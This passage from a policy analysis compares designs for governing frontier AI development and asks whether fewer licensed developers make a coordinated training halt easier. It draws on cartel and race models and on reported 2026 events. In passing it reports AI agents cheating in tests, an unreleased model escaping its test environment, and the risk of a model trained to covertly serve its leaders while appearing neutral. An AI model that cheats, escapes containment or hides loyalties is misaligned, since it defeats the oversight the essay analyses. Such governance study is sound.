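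This is a useful model for an AI licence because governments can control a developer without owning it if they hold something it cannot work without, such as permission to use advanced chips. But the satellite company's main duties were to cover the whole world and serve customers fairly, and outsiders can check those much more easily than they can check whether an AI system is safe.

Forethought acknowledges that AI has greater military value than satellites did, which would make governments less willing to share it. It also points out that the United States depends more on its allies, especially for chips, than it did with satellites. That dependence would help the allies win better terms, though it might also slow negotiations.

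The promise to renegotiate is harder to apply to AI. Europe could rely on it because its own technology was improving, which would strengthen its bargaining position over time. If a leading country's AI helped it build better AI, the leader's position might strengthen instead, and it would need its partners least when the review came.

### One state in charge

A national project would give all the decisions to one government. It could act quickly, and voters could in principle hold its leaders to account. But secrecy can weaken that accountability, as it did with the Manhattan Project. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew the project existed, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. A national AI project would be just as secret if its leaders thought they were in a race. Belfield's partnership of allies would also leave the final decisions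 to Washington.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours a project designed to limit the leading state without scaring it away, but warns that many of the details are probably wrong. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to do the work. The scheme is exclusive because members would need the project's permission to train any model above 10²⁷ FLOP.

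The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15%. Countries that kept to the rules without joining would share 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population. Other investors could buy the remaining 23%, but companies' shares would carry no votes. The United States could decide routine matters alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI, when to release it and which company to hire, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

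These figures give the United States more control than they seem to. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares dropped out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, enough to reach two thirds alone. The founders' separate vote would still restrain it, because at least five of the other eight would have to agree, but the proposal's draft treaty leaves that rule out. Any government negotiating such a treaty should insist on including it.

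The allies would also have physical safeguards. Half of the computing capacity would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all nine founding states would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founding state would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could use the weights unless six of the states agreed. These measures would have to work when the leading state had the most to gain by defeating them. It might, for instance, copy the weights while they were decrypted for ordinary use.

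If the project made $1 trillion a year and every country qualified, the 10% for outsiders would come to $100 billion, or about $12 for each person in the world. Countries that qualified would also get cheap, restricted access to the models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The promise would offer little protection if nobody outside the project could enforce it.

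### A company open to the world's investors

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that private companies develop AGI, with shares that people and governments all over the world can buy. His main example is a single American company, though he is neutral on whether there should be one or several. The government would set safety rules and could stop the company from developing or selling dangerous systems. To create a monopoly, it could require a licence to develop AGI and give one only to the approved company.

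Bostrom argues that property rights are older and better tested than any new international body, and that rivals are less likely to sabotage a project they partly own. He also thinks the arrangement would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Share ownership worldwide scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96.

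That comparison is more about who benefits than about who controls the developer. The richest 1% of people own almost half of global wealth and probably a larger part of its shares, so less than 1% of humanity might hold a majority of the votes. A majority of Americans is about 2% of humanity. Control by either group wouldn't be very democratic, but Bostrom's calculation doesn't show that open investment would spread control more widely.

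Share classes could concentrate control much further. Bostrom's illustration has Class A shares with one vote, Class B with ten and Class C with 1,000. Suppose a company issued 900 Class A, 90 Class B and 10 Class C shares. The Class C owners would have 10,000 of the 11,800 votes, or about 85%, but only 1% of the profits. Bostrom suggests that a single country might own up to 20% of the company, which would give it 1.7% of the votes if all its shares were Class A. He says both profits and votes should ideally be spread widely, so any real version should limit the extra votes attached to founders' shares.

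The plan also has to reassure investors that the host government won't seize the company, which makes the company harder to stop. Bostrom suggests putting data centres in several countries and giving foreign governments keys that keep them running. The keys are meant to deter an American takeover, but they would also let foreign governments shut down a dangerous project if enough of them agreed, as with chips that need several signatures. However, those governments might be shareholders, and a shutdown would cost them money. The company's many other investors would have the same reason to lobby against a safety order.

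Foreign investors might not get to use the products either, because the host government could restrict exports of the most capable models. Bostrom accepts that China would probably keep its own project for that reason. He presents the plan as close to the existing situation and says he isn't strongly convinced of it. Its main advantage is that companies could adopt much of it without waiting for a treaty.

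### Separate ways to stop the project

Other schemes make control of the project depend on its internal votes. A "multi-sovereign" proposal from 2026 would give states ways to halt the project that its managers could not take away. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing in a few monitored sites and develop AI there. Its executive would have strong powers, like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries created in the 1950s to run those industries jointly. A parliament could dismiss the executive, and the organisation could use its most advanced AI only for a few purposes, such as making AI safe and building defences.

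If a member state broke the rules, the organisation could cut off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to ordinary computing. A minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could switch off the organisation's computers remotely. As a last resort, a state could fire missiles at the computing sites, which the organisation would build far from cities to limit deaths.

A low threshold for stopping makes sense where a mistaken stop does much less harm than a mistaken continuation. But it would also let six governments halt the project to gain leverage in a trade dispute, so the members would need a fair procedure for restarting it. Few countries could destroy a defended site, so the missile option is shared much less evenly than the word "multi-sovereign" suggests. An attack on a site hosted by a nuclear power could start a war, and it would not retrieve a model already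 copied elsewhere. The remote switches are more promising, but they depend on chip security that is not yet reliable.

The designs assign the main decisions as follows:

| Decision | Intelsat from 1973 | Forethought's nine-founder plan | Bostrom's single company | Multi-sovereign proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to build | Board, by weighted vote | Project's board, with contractors doing the work | Company, within the host's rules | International executive |
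| Who may use it | Customers on equal terms | Two-thirds vote on release | Company, unless the host objects | Members, for approved uses |
| Who benefits | Investors and users | Investors, plus 10% for other countries | Shareholders and tax authorities | Members, which share the technology |
| Who can dismiss the leaders | Board | Not specified | Board and shareholders | Parliament |
| Who can shut it down | Board | Founders, with kill switches | Host, and perhaps foreign key holders | Executive, a minority of members or a single state by force |

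### Rivals or a single watched body

Supporters of licensing several developers argue that rivals restrain one another. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concluded that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power. The researchers stressed that they were very unsure and that a well-designed single project could be better than several badly regulated ones.

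Rival developers have experts who can recognise each other's misconduct and a commercial reason to expose it. They also sell their best models widely to win customers, which keeps the rest of the world more capable. A monopoly could keep its best system to itself. Its leaders might train a model to serve them secretly while it appeared neutral, and few outsiders would know enough to find out. A single project would probably also work more closely with the government, which would remove another independent centre of power. Its founders could write rules against all this, but a powerful project might ignore them, and a company would find it harder to get rid of its rivals.

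A single licensed developer could be easier to oversee, because inspectors could concentrate on one organisation and a parliament could question one set of leaders. It would also have less commercial reason for secrecy. Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's published report to avoid helping competitors. A sole developer could not give that reason, although it could still cite the danger of spies.

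Recent evidence gives some support to both sides. Much of what the public learned in 2026 about cheating by AI agents came from independent testers, such as Gray Swan and Britain's AI Security Institute, and not from rival developers. So having several developers does not guarantee that they will police each other well. But the testers' results were more informative because there were several companies to compare. OpenAI's best model cheated far less than Google's best, which showed that much of the cheating by Google's model was avoidable. If there were only one developer, its regulator could not make such comparisons.

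As a compromise, Forethought suggests that a central project could do only the main training and safety tests, then let several companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Alternatively, a leading developer could be required to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute. If better algorithms alone raised effective compute sixfold a year, a tenfold gap would equal about 15 months of progress, so rivals would stay fairly close. An exclusive scheme could apply this rule only to models below the threshold for the exclusive licence, since selling the weights of more capable models would give outsiders what they are forbidden to build.

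Forethought's 2026 nine-founder plan instead seeks at least a temporary monopoly. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the later plan relies on several governments, rather than several competing companies, to watch the project. That works only if those governments have their own experts inside the laboratory and can stop the project without the leading state's permission. If they only receive reports and a share of the profits, competing licence holders protect better against abuse of power.

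## Whether fewer developers make a halt easier

Some dangers would call for every developer to stop training at the same time. If one company's new model escaped its safeguards for reasons nobody understood, companies training similar models would need to stop too, at least until someone found the cause. A coordinated halt is an agreed stop to top-tier training by all the developers doing it. Supporters of a small licensed group argue that three companies could manage this more easily than twenty.

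### The chance that everyone stops

Say that n developers agree to stop, and each keeps its word with probability p, whatever the others do. The probability that all of them stop is

P = pⁿ

If each developer independently has a 90% chance of stopping, the chance that all of them stop is 73% with three developers, 53% with six and 12% with twenty. For twenty developers to have a 90% chance of all stopping, each would need a 99.5% chance of stopping.

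Nobody has measured p, the probability that a developer would stop, for any AI developer, and it may depend on how many developers there are. If developers decide independently, six that are each 95% likely to stop are about as likely to all stop as three that are each 90% likely. Both groups are slightly more likely to stop completely than a single developer with a 70% chance of stopping. Supporters of a small group therefore also need to show that its members would be at least as willing to stop as the members of a larger one.

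The formula also assumes that developers decide independently, but in practice they would watch each other and the government. If they all stopped or all continued depending on whether they expected the government to enforce the halt, P would be 0.9 for any number of developers. Counting a halt as a failure unless everyone complies is also strict. If the weakest of twenty developers carried on, the others would still gain the time it took that developer to catch up.

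Large groups have sometimes halted their work. In July 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Many laboratories could have done them, but there is no well-known case of anyone breaking the moratorium before a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it with safety rules the following February. The moratorium covered only a few kinds of experiment and most laboratories lost little by observing it, whereas AI developers would lose far more in a halt.

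### The temptation to restart

A halt would have to last for months or years, and any developer could break it at any time. Cartels have the same problem, because each member can profit by secretly undercutting the agreed price.

In the standard economic model, n equal companies share a profit of π in each period while they all keep the agreement, so each earns π/n. A company that cheats takes the whole π for one period, before the others find out. After that they compete so hard that nobody makes a profit again. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the present value of a dollar that arrives one period later, so a patient company has a high δ. Keeping the agreement for ever is worth

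(π/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (n(1 − δ))

while cheating is worth π. Keeping the agreement is at least as profitable when

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two companies therefore need a discount factor of at least 0.5, three need 0.67, six need 0.83 and twenty need 0.95. Companies in a larger group have to be more patient because each has a smaller share of the profit to lose by breaking the agreement but could still gain all of it.

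A halt resembles a cartel in that licence holders might profit from stopping together. They could keep selling their existing models and save the cost of training new ones.

In the model, a period lasts as long as it takes to catch a cheat, and inspectors can shorten that time. If companies value a dollar next year at 80 cents, and it takes a year to discover cheating, the agreement can hold among at most five of them. If inspectors report every month, companies value a dollar one period away at about 98 cents, and the agreement can hold among up to 54. On these assumptions, more frequent inspection would make a halt easier to sustain than reducing the number of developers from twenty to five would.

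The condition may fail if one defection brings a lasting lead. In the basic model the cheat earns nothing once the others find out. If it instead kept a share k of the total profit for ever, because its rivals could not catch up, the condition would become

δ ≥ (1 − 1/n) / (1 − k)

With three companies, the discount factor has to be at least 0.83 if k is 20%, compared with 0.67 if k is zero. Once k reaches 1/n, no amount of patience is enough, because the cheat earns at least as much after getting caught as it would have earned by cooperating. A smaller group can therefore tolerate a larger lead, which has to stay below a third of the profit for three companies and below a sixth for six.

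How long a defector's lead would last is uncertain. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than a few months' lead in research. This suggests a defector with few chips would soon lose its lead. But Parrack also expects computing power to speed up research more as AI improves, so a defector with the most chips might never lose its lead.

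The threat of retaliation that holds a cartel together also works less well for a halt. Cartel members punish a cheater by cutting their prices, which does the public no harm. Developers would do it by restarting their own training, which would bring back the danger that made them stop, so a cheater might reasonably bet that they would hesitate.

The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 shows that a very small group can halt without a treaty or inspectors. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that November, and the halt lasted almost three years, although the United States announced at the end of 1959 that it no longer considered itself bound. In August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume, and it tested a bomb two days later. It carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, which must have taken long preparation, and the United States resumed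 that September. France, which had not joined the moratorium, had tested its first bomb in 1960. Three countries were few enough to stop together, but without inspectors none could be sure that the others were not preparing to resume.

### Experiments with small markets

Economists have tested how the number of companies matters by having people play the part of companies. *Two are few and four are many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) reviews earlier experiments and reports new ones with markets of two, three, four and five firms. Participants chose how much to produce in each round. The price fell as total output rose, so the firms together made the most money if they all held back, but each could earn more by producing extra while the others held back.

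For example, if the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 1 to make, the firms maximise their joint profit by producing 49.5 units between them. If each firm instead maximises its own profit given the others' output, two firms produce 66 units in total, three about 74 and four about 79. These are called the Nash outputs, and total output well below them is a sign of collusion.

Huck and colleagues found some collusion in markets with two firms, while markets with three tended to produce the Nash output. Markets with four or five firms never colluded, and some became so competitive that firms made almost no profit. If these results carried over to AI, reducing the number of developers from twenty to six would not make a halt easier, and even three developers might be too many to coordinate one.

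Later research mostly supports the effect but adds qualifications. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several studies in which smaller markets colluded more. In one, collusion increased as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. Another found more collusion with two firms than with three, but the difference was not significant when the participants were managers. In both, the effect appeared when participants could not communicate, whereas the heads of AI companies can talk to each other. Cooperation also increases in longer experiments. Groups of two and three that competed hard for the first 25 to 50 rounds gradually became more collusive over 1,200 rounds.

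The ability to punish a particular developer may matter more than the number of developers. Roux and Thöni confirmed in 2015 that larger groups collude less when firms cannot punish a particular rival. When firms could, collusion became possible in larger markets too, and the effect of such punishment seemed even stronger there. Revoking a licence is this kind of punishment, because it hurts the company that broke the rules, and other companies don't have to restart training to punish it.

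The experiments still differ greatly from an AI halt. Participants played for small sums, knew the rules and could quickly see when others cheated. None could gain a permanent lead.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the number of developers affects safety. Developers in the model choose how careful to be and have no option to stop, but the pressure to cut precautions is much the same as the pressure to leave a halt.

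In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. When μ is high, skill matters more than risk-taking.

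Take the case in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se. But it also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

s = μ / (en)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams rises. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know only their own capabilities and when everyone knows everyone's. With an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

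| Teams | Nobody knows any capability, μ = 1 | Each knows its own, μ = 1 | Everyone knows all, μ = 1 | Each knows its own, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% | 5% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% | 3% |
| 6 | 67% | 76% | 72% | 6% |
| 20 | 90% | 91% | 90% | 64% |

When skill counts for little, fewer teams are always safer, but when it counts for a lot and teams know only their own capabilities, three teams are slightly safer than two. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. The paper's main advice is still to encourage teams to merge and to reduce the enmity between them.

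The danger is lowest when nobody knows any team's capability, but it does not rise steadily with knowledge. At μ = 1, disaster is less likely when everyone knows all the capabilities than when each team knows only its own. The safety benefit of ignorance still complicates a halt, because developers want proof that their rivals have stopped. Inspectors could partly avoid this problem by reporting whether each developer had stopped without revealing how good its models were. However, AI companies already publish their test scores, so much of this information is public.

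The percentages come from a model that assumes a race with a single winner and no regulator, so they cannot predict the risk from real companies. A lone developer in this model would take complete precautions because it would have nobody to beat. A real one might still hurry because of investors or a foreign rival.

### What a licence adds

Exclusive licensing would make clear who has to stop in a halt, because only licence holders could legally train above the licensing threshold. Companies cannot agree to stop together without knowing this, and today the list is vague. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes a White House official who counted "at least five frontier AI labs" in March. But a national licence would not cover foreign developers, so a worldwide halt would need either an international licence or several governments that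 each controlled their own licence holders.

Inspectors would already be on site. In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the access that employees have, and he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls this access the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. He is right about a halt, because an evaluator with no regulator behind it can tell the public that a company has restarted but cannot make the company stop.

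The penalty for cheating would be the loss of the company's licence. In the cartel model, the company could then not keep its lead, so k would fall back towards zero, provided that the regulator could also stop it using the new model. The threat weakens during a long halt, though, because the right to train is worth little to a company that might be unable to use it for years. At the discount factor of 0.8 a year used above, profits that begin after a five-year halt are worth a third as much as profits that begin today, and after a ten-year halt about a tenth as much. A law could restore the threat by letting the regulator also suspend sales of the company's existing models or its access to advanced chips.

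Governments may also be reluctant to revoke a licence when few companies hold one. In 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen, one of the five big accounting firms, of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. Andersen gave up its licences to audit public companies and collapsed, leaving four big firms to audit most large companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. When prosecutors found in 2005 that KPMG had sold illegal tax shelters, they accepted a $456 million settlement instead of going to trial, and many observers thought they feared being left with three firms. An AI regulator with three licence holders, each serving hospitals, banks and the armed forces, would fear losing one even more, so temporary suspensions and fines would be more believable threats than permanent revocation.

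### Competition law

Companies that agreed among themselves to a halt might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause looks very much like such an agreement.

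Felstead tests the point on *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. Work would resume after someone had investigated the problem and the models met set safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how the companies commit themselves:

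- If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and so little risk.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement to pause, a court could find it illegal per se.
- If each company contracts separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, although one company's failed test still restricts another's output.
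- If a statute requires the pause, most of the problem disappears, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy.

To make a halt work, companies would need to commit themselves, notify each other, check compliance and punish cheating, all of which would create evidence of an illegal agreement. A safety defence might not succeed. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. A court might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe that would harm people outside the market. But a company that lost would owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not.

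A top-tier licence could provide the legally safest way to halt. If the statute let the regulator order every licence holder to stop, the companies would be obeying the regulator and would not need an agreement with each other. Informal encouragement from officials would not be enough. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support prices, and held that tacit approval by officials gave them no immunity. The White House accord is voluntary, so it would also be poor protection.

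Companies already have some legal room to coordinate a halt. American courts allow competitors to lobby together for a law that would restrict them all, so AI companies could jointly ask Congress for a halt. The Defense Production Act also lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against competition claims. Officials used it in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Using the Act for a halt would be difficult, because it would mean arguing that stopping production served national defence.

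In February 2026 the US competition authorities asked for comments on new guidance for collaboration between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, replied by asking for explicit protection for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. A Lawfare article from March suggested that Congress could copy the exemption that already covers sharing information about cyberattacks. Extending such an exemption to a halt would be harder, because a halt restricts what customers can buy.

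Fear of competition law seems to affect companies' behaviour, though unevenly. An article in Just Security blames it for American companies' lack of joint action against Chinese rivals that distil their models. Yet Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun to share information about such copying through an industry body. They evidently found a lawful way to cooperate a little when all of them stood to gain. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies could profit greatly from a halt that let them keep selling their old models without new competition.

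### Why a small group might refuse

Having fewer companies makes it easier for them to stop together, but also easier for them to resist an order to stop. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups organise more easily than large ones because each member has more at stake. If a halt cost the industry $120 billion a year, each of three equal companies would lose $40 billion, while each of twenty would lose $6 billion. Each of the three could justify spending far more on lobbyists, lawsuits and advertising, and would need to persuade only two others to join in.

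Governments would also have a lot to lose from a halt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that about a third of the country's wealth depends on those shares. A finance minister would therefore have reason to oppose a halt even if the licence holders didn't. Concentrating the industry in a few listed companies would make pressure against a halt easier to direct.

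The people who run AI companies may sincerely want a halt and still be unable to act against their interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for the race to slow. Karpf accepts that the concern may be genuine, but argues that the industry cannot be trusted to restrain itself. A licensing scheme that relied on the licensed developers to propose a halt would face the same conflict of interest.

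A single developer can halt without needing anyone else to agree or comply. But if its directors decide that one more training run is worth the risk, no rival will object and no other company's restraint will embarrass them. Whether to halt then depends on their judgement, unless an outside body can overrule them. A monopoly with such a body is probably the easiest arrangement to halt. Without one, three developers that can watch each other may be safer.

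### Calls to slow down in 2026

The events of 2026 partly test whether having fewer developers makes a halt easier, because only about half a dozen companies were working at the frontier and most of their leaders said publicly that they wanted to slow down. In 2023, by contrast, the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked all developers to pause their largest training runs for six months, and none did. That year Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, three of OpenAI's leaders, wrote that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult and might require something like global surveillance.

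In June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option of a coordinated pause, according to Axios. It wrote that it would probably slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so in a way that others could verify. In July employees of the leading companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, but it does not ask for a halt. It explains that competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The letter eventually had 1,386 signatories, and Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among them.

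*OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described OpenAI's appeal to slow the race on September 9. Two days later, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, though agreement might be difficult. Amodei's essay followed that weekend. It proposed outside evaluators, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then talks with authoritarian governments, but said that pacing did not mean halting training. Altman and Elon Musk both backed slowing down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) listed competition, profit and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles, and reported Altman's view that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or a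 competition-law exemption.

None of this had produced a joint halt by early December, but the companies did stop some work on their own. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI later said that a September pause in training and testing its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment.

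So a company can stop alone, at least briefly, despite the letter's warning about competitive pressure. But competition seems to make such a pause much shorter. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, while the legislation that Amodei outlined the same month would make every company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic may have had other reasons for the shorter period, but a company would more readily accept a longer wait if its rivals had to wait too.

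On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity but did not say where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

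In the cartel model, those gaps are the lack of a definition of cheating, a way to detect it and a punishment for it. Half a dozen companies whose leaders largely agreed had not filled them by early December, which is fairly good evidence that having few developers is not enough. A licensing law could fill all of them, whether it licensed three developers or ten. OpenAI does not ask for fewer developers, and its *People must remain in control of the future* says competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.
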